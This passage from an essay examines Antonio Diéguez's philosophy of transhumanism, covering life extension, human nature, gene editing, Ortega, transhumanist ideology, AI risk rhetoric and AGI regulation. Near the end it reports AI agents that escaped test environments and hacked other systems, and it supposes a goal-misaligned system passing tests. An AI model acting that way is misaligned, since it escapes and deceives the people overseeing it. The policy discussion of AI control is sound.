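He also doubts that improving individuals would necessarily improve society. In 2019 he wrote that enhanced people might form a huge club of self-sufficient loners who don't care what happens to anyone else.

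### The promise of defeating death

Diéguez takes biological ways of overcoming the body's limits more seriously than uploading, which is more drastic. Lifespan varies enormously among animals. The hydra, a small freshwater creature, shows no sign of ageing, and Greenland sharks can live for four hundred years. If ageing results from identifiable biological mechanisms, people may learn to control them.

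Experiments on mice lend this some support. A team led by María Blasco, at Spain's national cancer research centre, bred mice with unusually long telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. The mice lived about 13 per cent longer, according to a figure Quer takes from Diéguez's book. Juan Carlos Izpisúa's team worked with mice that had a disease that made them age prematurely, and lengthened their lives by 30 per cent by altering the activity of four genes. Because those mice were ill, the result is weaker evidence of how far a normal lifespan can be extended.

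Diéguez concluded in 2019 that science gave no good reason to expect human lifespans even to double, let alone death to end. A well-known review had listed nine main causes of ageing, and a forecast in *The Lancet* put the likely gain in life expectancy by 2040 at 4.4 years. He has since become a little more hopeful, telling Catalán in 2025 that many scientists accept that people might live to 150 or more, although trials in humans had so far produced modest results.

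Diéguez's worries about radical life extension are mostly social. The rich might turn their economic advantage into a biological one, strict birth control would probably be necessary, and one generation, with young bodies but pensioners' minds, would occupy the planet almost permanently. He does not rely on the argument, made by many opponents of life extension, that death gives life its meaning, or even that a person has a definite identity only because their life ends. He finds that argument unconvincing.

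None of this is an argument against a few more healthy decades, which he told Catalán would be desirable because they would help people complete a meaningful life project. Yet he ends the 2019 essay close to the view he had declined to defend, saying that if an indefinite life ever became available, staying human would mean learning to appreciate death.

### Human nature and the exchange with Marcos

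Critics such as Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas see human nature as the basis of dignity or of moral life, and want to protect it from technology. Diéguez rejects their argument for two reasons. First, they assume what they have to prove, since transhumanists deny that there is a natural order which people may not alter. Second, the argument fits badly with evolutionary biology, because a species has no essence, that is, no set of properties that every member must have and that together suffice for membership. Quer explains that, in *Cuerpos inadecuados*, Diéguez holds that people are human because they descend from other humans, and that not even the genome provides a better test.

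Diéguez suggests that if people want to keep speaking of human nature, they should use the term for a cluster of traits that tend to occur together because underlying mechanisms, biological and otherwise, make them reinforce one another. Evolution produced this cluster and can change it. He therefore sees no reason why people should not change it too, as long as the change is feasible and desirable, harms no third party and respects individual freedom.

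The argument removes a reason for prohibiting everything, but leaves open which changes are desirable. Marcos agrees with Diéguez that we should judge technologies one by one, but says we need a criterion to do so, and thinks Diéguez is wrong to look for it in Ortega's philosophy of technology. Marcos considers that philosophy original, but thinks it cannot guide practical decisions because Ortega denies that humans have a nature. According to Marcos, Diéguez rejects human nature too quickly because he understands it in Plato's way, as a fixed and perfect form. Marcos thinks an Aristotelian concept of human nature would be the best source of criteria.

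In *Filosofía de la naturaleza humana*, Marcos (2010) had described that concept as a unity of animal, social and rational aspects. On this view, one could object to an enhancement that made people cleverer but unable to live with others, because it would develop the rational aspect at the expense of the social one. The two philosophers are closer on uploading. In *Caverna 2.0. Las raíces dualistas del transhumanismo*, Marcos and Pérez Marcos (2019) also trace transhumanism to dualism.

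Diéguez's answer is spread across several places. He had dealt with part of the objection in 2014, four years before Marcos raised it. Ortega wrote that man has no nature but history, yet he also called the human being an "ontological centaur", partly natural and partly not. Diéguez is willing to call the natural part "human nature", as long as nobody takes it to mean a set of unchangeable properties. In *Isegoría* he cites Marcos and doubts that any concept of human nature compatible with science can support moral limits, but says the debate is far from settled. The agreed but revisable criteria he described to Catalán would also cover what is proper to human beings.

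Diéguez and Marcos therefore disagree less than their labels suggest. Both would consult the facts about human beings before approving an enhancement. But Marcos has to explain why belonging to human nature makes a trait worth keeping, since ageing and aggression arguably belong to it as much as friendship does. Diéguez has to explain what would make a criterion right and not merely popular.

### Gene editing, case by case

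Diéguez knows the defenders of enhancement personally. According to Echeverría, he spent a year at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, whose director, Julian Savulescu, is one of the best known. The centre was one floor above Bostrom's institute.

He Jiankui's experiment was wrong on almost any ethical theory, because he edited the twins' genes to make them immune to HIV long before anyone could do so safely. It also failed the US National Academies' requirement that there be no reasonable alternative, since fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child. We therefore can't learn much from the outcry about what to do once the technique is safe. One of the two appeals for a moratorium that followed described such experiments as irresponsible at present and called for wide public discussion before any change in the law. Diéguez points out that it would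 not have restricted research on embryos that nobody intends to implant.

Whether parents may improve a healthy child is a harder question, and Diéguez seems to have changed his mind about it. In 2014 he accepted heritable editing against grave disease but was wary of enhancement, partly because of Habermas's argument that people who know someone else designed them may feel less free to lead their own lives. In *Cuerpos inadecuados* he replies that choosing some of a child's traits does not determine the child's life. He argues that an edited child would be no less free than one who got its genes by chance, and that to think otherwise exaggerates the power of genes.

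This is a good reply to a genetic determinist, but Habermas need not be one. A girl whose parents paid for a musical ear may feel obliged to take up the violin because she knows what they wanted, even though nothing in her genes makes her do so.

Diéguez is cautious, on scientific grounds, about genetically enhancing complicated traits. A gene often affects several traits, and its effect may depend on which other genes are present. Studies that compare the genomes of large numbers of people suggest that thousands of genes may be involved in intelligence, all of them interacting with the environment. He considers it unrealistic to expect genetic engineering to raise intelligence in the foreseeable future. He considers drugs that improve physical or emotional capacities much more feasible.

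The number of genes involved is a strong objection to gene editing but a weaker one to embryo selection. Parents can choose among embryos by a statistical score without knowing what each gene does, although they are limited to the variation in their own embryos.

Diéguez also quotes a useful rule of thumb from the German Ethics Council, which is that objections to an intervention become more plausible the more complex the trait's causes are and the less urgent the reasons for changing it. By this rule, preventing a single-gene disease that kills in childhood would be the best use of editing, and raising intelligence by a few points would be one of the worst.

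### Ortega and the crisis of desires

Diéguez turns to Ortega to work out what is worth wanting, since that rule covers only how cautious to be. Ortega defined technology as the reform of nature to satisfy human needs. For Ortega, the important needs come from wanting to live well, which requires things that are biologically superfluous. Instinct could have met the biological needs. What living well means depends on the life each person is trying to make, as a "novelist" of themselves. An English gentleman wants comforts and so creates technology, whereas a Spanish *hidalgo*, a minor nobleman, prefers to reduce his needs.

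People can use technology to carry out such a project, but they have to form the project themselves. Ortega thought that by the 1930s technology had given people so many possibilities that they no longer knew what to wish for, and he called this the "crisis of desires". His example is the newly rich man who buys a car, a player piano and a gramophone only because other people want them.

Diéguez fears that the same thing would happen in a market for genes. Parents would follow fashion or social pressure, and might order children fit for war, for sport or for looking good in the media. The mistake is harmless with a gramophone, but here it would affect another person's body and mind. He told Catalán that AI now presents a similar problem, because it is developing so fast that we are not sure what we want it for.

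From this he derives a general aim. An enhancement is acceptable if it helps someone create an authentic human life in freedom. He adds several distinctions:

- Better health in old age has a clear social use, unlike above-average height or a particular skin colour.
- Strengthening a capacity that people already have, such as memory, needs less justification than adding one that no human ideal ever included, such as seeing ultraviolet light or finding one's way by echo.
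- Even a familiar capacity can become a burden if it grows so strong that its owner can no longer deal normally with other people.

Diéguez rejects outright the deliberate creation of a posthuman. Technology adapts the world to human beings, and he thinks it would be absurd to complete that adaptation by doing away with them. His example is redesigning our bodies to suit a planet we have ruined. He also cannot imagine the last Neanderthals celebrating their replacement by a superior species.

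Ortega's idea of a life project settles the easy cases. Removing a grave hereditary disease is acceptable because the disease would have prevented almost any project, while choosing height for fashion is not. But an embryo has no project yet, so parents can only ask whether an edit would leave the child more lives to choose from. A better memory might do that, or it might make painful experiences harder to leave behind, and parents can't tell from Ortega's work which to expect.

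The appeal to past ideals also rules out less than it seems to. Following the Ortega scholar José Lasaga, Diéguez says that the past limits what we can reasonably want to become. Yet he acknowledges that people have longed for eternal youth throughout history. By that standard, it is far more reasonable to want an endless life than to want echolocation, although he finds the prospect of endless life more troubling.

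Marcos is right that Ortega provides no criterion that could decide a disputed case by itself. Diéguez doesn't claim that he does. He thinks it unwise to look for an absolute criterion and expects people to argue out the details as each technique arrives. Under his approach, they would ask whose desire a proposed enhancement serves and what kind of life it would make possible. A regulator would still need other grounds for approving or rejecting it, such as evidence of safety and a fair way of settling disagreements.

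## Transhumanism as ideology and the public control of AI

Diéguez expects people to debate, case by case, which enhancements to allow, but he doesn't think the debate is neutral. In the *Isegoría* article, he treats transhumanist talk as an ideology that, whatever its supporters intend, justifies certain technological practices and promotes changing the world to suit certain values.

### How the ideology works

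Talk of a posthuman future favors some technology policies over others by making them look natural and urgent. It also acts as a painkiller, because people who expect technology to end disease and death have less reason to worry about the problems it causes now. The promise that humanity will soon direct its own evolution makes up for the widespread feeling that nobody controls technology or its effects on the planet.

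The French philosopher Bruno Latour argued that since the 1980s the ruling classes have given up on a common future in which everyone prospers, and want only to get themselves to safety. Diéguez thinks transhumanism both justifies this attitude and hides it, by telling a wide public that they too can escape to Mars or into digital immortality. He calls it an escape movement for a few and a smokescreen for everyone else. Humanists wanted to improve life for all human beings, but Diéguez thinks transhumanists will eventually have to choose between human interests and posthuman ones.

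Diéguez also says that transhumanist talk promotes business interests, and gives the example of pressure on medicines agencies to accept that ageing is a disease. If they did, laboratories could easily begin human trials of anti-ageing treatments and sell the successful ones in a potentially enormous market. Still, he finds good philosophical reasons for calling ageing a disease. He is not convinced by the usual objections that it is natural and happens to everyone, because all diseases are natural and some, such as flu, are universal.

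So by his own account, an idea can serve an industry and still be correct. The example also only shows that transhumanists and drug companies want the same thing. To show that transhumanist talk makes a difference, Diéguez would need a case where an agency or government decided differently because of it, and he gives none. In the 2026 essay, he says such ideas already help justify spending more on AI research and less on other things. That is plausible, but companies that expect to profit from AI would press for the spending anyway.

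### Determinism and the race to build

People are less likely to resist a technology if they think resistance is pointless. Technological determinism is therefore one of the more important assumptions that Diéguez finds in transhumanism. If it is true, no ban or international law can hold back the transformation of human beings for long. Yet many transhumanists who believe people cannot prevent the technology's use also expect engineers to gain complete control over its safety, including the side effects of gene editing.

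In the 2001 article, Diéguez follows the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in finding only two reasons for a project that would end in our replacement. One is that technological progress is unstoppable. Diéguez answers that this assumes what it has to prove, and that experience contradicts it, since many technologies fail or never get started because of public opinion or other social factors. We can't give up technology, but we can refuse to treat everything possible as compulsory. This argument refutes determinism as a general law, but it doesn't show that people can stop a technology that promises as much money and military power as AI does.

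The other reason given is that if we do not build the machines, others worse than us will. Moravec had warned that if the United States unilaterally stopped developing technology, it would soon succumb to Soviet military power or to the economic success of its trading partners. Diéguez calls this kind of reasoning morally unacceptable and says it cannot justify any responsible action. It is worthless as an excuse, just as a burglar can't plead that someone else would have robbed the house, but it is also a prediction about rivals that may be true. A laboratory that considers its competitors careless may believe it makes the world safer by staying ahead of them. To answer it, a critic has to show that the competitors would stop too, or that racing them makes everybody less safe. In the governance chapter, Diéguez admits that his own proposals risk being wishful thinking, since China is already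 the second power in AI and Russia hopes to become a power too.

### The apocalypse in Silicon Valley

Diéguez suspected as early as 2001 that technological millenarianism contained a good deal of propaganda. AI research needed large sums, and the predictions of Moravec and Minsky attracted attention to it. He also thought that belief in a coming age of fulfilment makes any sacrifice easier to justify, which would explain why both men seemed untroubled by the suffering they foresaw.

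In the 2026 essay, Diéguez traces this belief back to Russian cosmism in the late nineteenth century, and cites the historian David Noble, who connected enthusiasm for technology with Christian hopes of redemption. Diéguez considers the political use of these ideas new, along with the power of the people who promote them. He writes that technology magnates who reject all regulation argue roughly that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy humanity, while one aligned with our interests would save it. They claim that only they know how to build the aligned kind, so governments must leave them free to act.

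Diéguez asked Gemini, Google's AI model, whether the executives were sincere. The reply was that many may really be terrified, but that their warnings are also a powerful marketing tool for justifying projects, influencing politics and attracting capital. Diéguez calls this a good answer and says he also suspects a marketing strategy. This remains a suspicion, because a language model's answer is not evidence of what executives think.

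Diéguez discusses several people who want very different things. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the surveillance and data company Palantir, expects an Antichrist who will exploit fear of technology to unite the nations, probably under a world government that promises peace and safety. As Diéguez reads him, Thiel thinks faster technological progress helps hold the Antichrist back. Diéguez finds it ironic that Thiel's Antichrist gains power by talking constantly about Armageddon, as Thiel himself does. He also notes that Thiel, a libertarian who says he wants to escape politics, depends on huge government contracts.

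Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned about superintelligence for some twenty years, wants almost the opposite. Diéguez grants that Yudkowsky is one of the harshest critics of how companies develop AI, but says he owes his fame mainly to having asked in 2023 for the closure of the big AI research centres and suggested bombing those who resisted. Yudkowsky's article for TIME does end with a call to "shut it all down". In it he proposes an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training, and a register of the specialised chips. He suggests bombing as a way to enforce this agreement. If a country outside it were building a large computing cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

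The paraphrase is therefore correct that Yudkowsky accepts military force, but it omits that states would use this force against a building to enforce an international agreement. Two days later, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not proposed a nuclear first strike, although he did accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. There are good reasons to find this reckless, but it is the opposite of asking governments to leave Silicon Valley alone. The global authority that Yudkowsky thinks necessary for survival is close to what Thiel fears most. The essay mentions Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, only to say that its title "speaks for itself", and discusses none of its arguments.

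Diéguez is similarly brief with Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten risk. Ord and those who agree with him argue that even a much smaller probability would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake. Diéguez reports this argument without answering it. He can still object to Ord's figure, but not to the reasoning, because he used it himself in the governance chapter, where he argued for strict regulation on the grounds that superintelligence is not impossible and would be enormously risky.

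Diéguez concludes that people should contain Silicon Valley, a phrase he takes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He considers this more urgent and easier than containing AI itself, which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar had called for. He argues that if the executives really are working towards a posthuman phase, they are not working for the good of humanity. He adds that institutions, laws and schools have contributed as much to human well-being as machines have.

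### Warnings and the interests behind them

Even if the marketing suspicion is correct, it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from fear of burglars, but we would have to look at crime figures to find out how common burglary is. The suspicion is a reason to seek evidence from people who don't profit from the fear.

Some of these people agree with the warning. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio believes companies competing for dominance could bring extinction closer. Bengio told an audience at Davos in 2025 that companies were pouring resources into AI agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", according to Fortune (2026). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged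 safety-minded staff to resign. The researcher Jacob Coxon had already left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026). Marketing does not explain why people would give up a job in the industry or advise others to, though companies may still use such warnings.

The executives also differ from one another more than the essay suggests. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal doesn't fit a picture of magnates who want no restraint.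 But an agreement among laboratories is not public regulation, and Diéguez could reply that the companies would still decide what counts as safe.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Diéguez has argued for twenty-five years that apocalyptic talk about machines distracts people from the problems computers already cause. In 2001 he wrote that such talk about robots drew attention away from people's growing dependence on computers for important decisions, and from the way these systems dilute responsibility. In the governance chapter he lists newer problems, such as the use of personal data by large companies, biased algorithms in hiring and lending, face recognition in public places, disinformation and autonomous weapons. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* made the same complaint in 2023, when they urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

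Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

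The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The corresponding ratings for immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and showed no reliable change in the third. Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read such headlines rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold of significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third study found no such effect, only a rise of 0.11 points that was well within chance, so Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

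This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present, but weaker evidence against Diéguez, who is mostly concerned with public debate and policy. Someone filling in a questionnaire can worry more about everything at once, but parliaments have limited time and research agencies have limited budgets. Reading five headlines is also very different from seeing years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulation as open questions.

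There are other reasons to doubt that talk of extinction is an effective smokescreen. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not mobilised the public for long, whereas concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harms. This supports Diéguez's criticism of the executives more than his criticism of talk about extinction.

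### What machines do

The governance chapter provides a better basis for policy than the argument about ideology, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Diéguez argues that the control problem remains even if AI continues human intelligence "by stupid means", as Floridi holds, or if machines only generalise from data while people invent new hypotheses, as the computer scientist Erik Larson holds. He allows that both may be right, but argues that a machine's decisions affect people just as much whether or not it understands them.

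Yudkowsky makes a similar point in TIME, writing that none of the danger depends on whether AI is conscious. The argument is sound, but whether a system understands its situation may still affect what kind of control people need. A system that misreads an unfamiliar situation needs testing and human review, but one that understands the situation very well and pursues the wrong goal might pass the tests.

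For the form of control, Diéguez turns to the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who distinguishes three ways in which people can exercise democratic control. They can put direct pressure on those in power, steer them through associations and groups, or rely on institutions. Diéguez thinks direct pressure has hardly any effect on technology companies, and that associations are ineffective here and hard to organise. That leaves independent agencies or committees with a firm public mandate. He sets out eight requirements for effective control:

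1. Safety in design, including plans for likely malfunctions.
2. Enough knowledge of how a system works to reconstruct the reasons for a bad result. Black boxes should not make fundamental decisions about people's lives.
3. Priorities that political programmes set for the common good, with special attention to those who stand to lose most, rather than priorities that follow from commercial success.
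4. Human aims and values in the machines' own decisions.
5. Limits on the control that machines have over people, who should always be able to make the final decision.
6. A say for citizens in the research agenda and in design, with an assessment of likely effects beforehand.
7. Agile regulators with powers of compulsion, and courts that can hold manufacturers and programmers liable.
8. Technological education for everyone.

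Diéguez says his list resembles existing guidelines from the OECD and the European Commission's experts. Some items are much harder to achieve than others. A government can legislate for liability, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a machine's decisions reflect human values, which is a large part of the control problem. Diéguez recognizes this, and asks whose values engineers should build in and how long a machine would keep them. He also worries that a machine told to solve global warming might do so by exterminating most of humanity.

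The argument for agencies is also incomplete, because the weakness of other kinds of control doesn't show that agencies would be effective. Diéguez himself cites a study of four large North American universities in which more than half of the AI-ethics researchers with known funding had taken money from big technology companies. A regulator would probably have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

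### Regulating research on general AI

Diéguez demands more for AGI. He wants strict regulation and close monitoring of any research that aims at it until there are "certain guarantees" that the control problem can be solved. This is milder than his position in 2016, when he suggested giving up general AI for good. That suggestion had a similar aim to the halt Yudkowsky proposed seven years later, but the means were different.

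The milder position may be less stable than it looks. In the same passage, Diéguez accepts Bostrom's warning that everything might go well with narrow systems, and even in the early stages of AGI, then go irreversibly wrong without notice. If so, a good record with today's systems guarantees little about later ones. A regulator who demanded a real guarantee might never approve the research, which would amount to the ban of 2016. A regulator who accepted less would be taking the risk that Diéguez wants to avoid. He says that nobody can expect complete safety, but he does not say how much would be enough.

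European law now meets part of his demand. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). These powers are a good example of the compulsion in his seventh requirement. But he wanted supervision of the research itself, and a dangerous system could do harm before it reaches any market. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

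Diéguez sees no conflict between strict rules for AGI research and his insistence on putting present harms first. He says that regulation is needed whether or not one believes in an existential risk, and that it should not centre on one. Much of the work overlaps, since an agency that can inspect a hiring algorithm and compel its owner to correct it has some of the staff and legal powers it would need for a more dangerous system. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that the social and political harms of existing systems may make other existential risks worse, in which case reducing those harms would also reduce those risks.

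The two aims compete when money, experts and legislative time are short. Diéguez ranks present harms first because he thinks the dangers of superintelligence will not arise for a long time, if ever. That was easier to assume in 2021, when he could still describe every AI system as narrow. Even a distant danger can be urgent if preparing for it takes long enough. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could well take thirty years. If he is roughly right, a government that dealt with biased algorithms before the control problem might start on the second too late, even if AGI were decades away.
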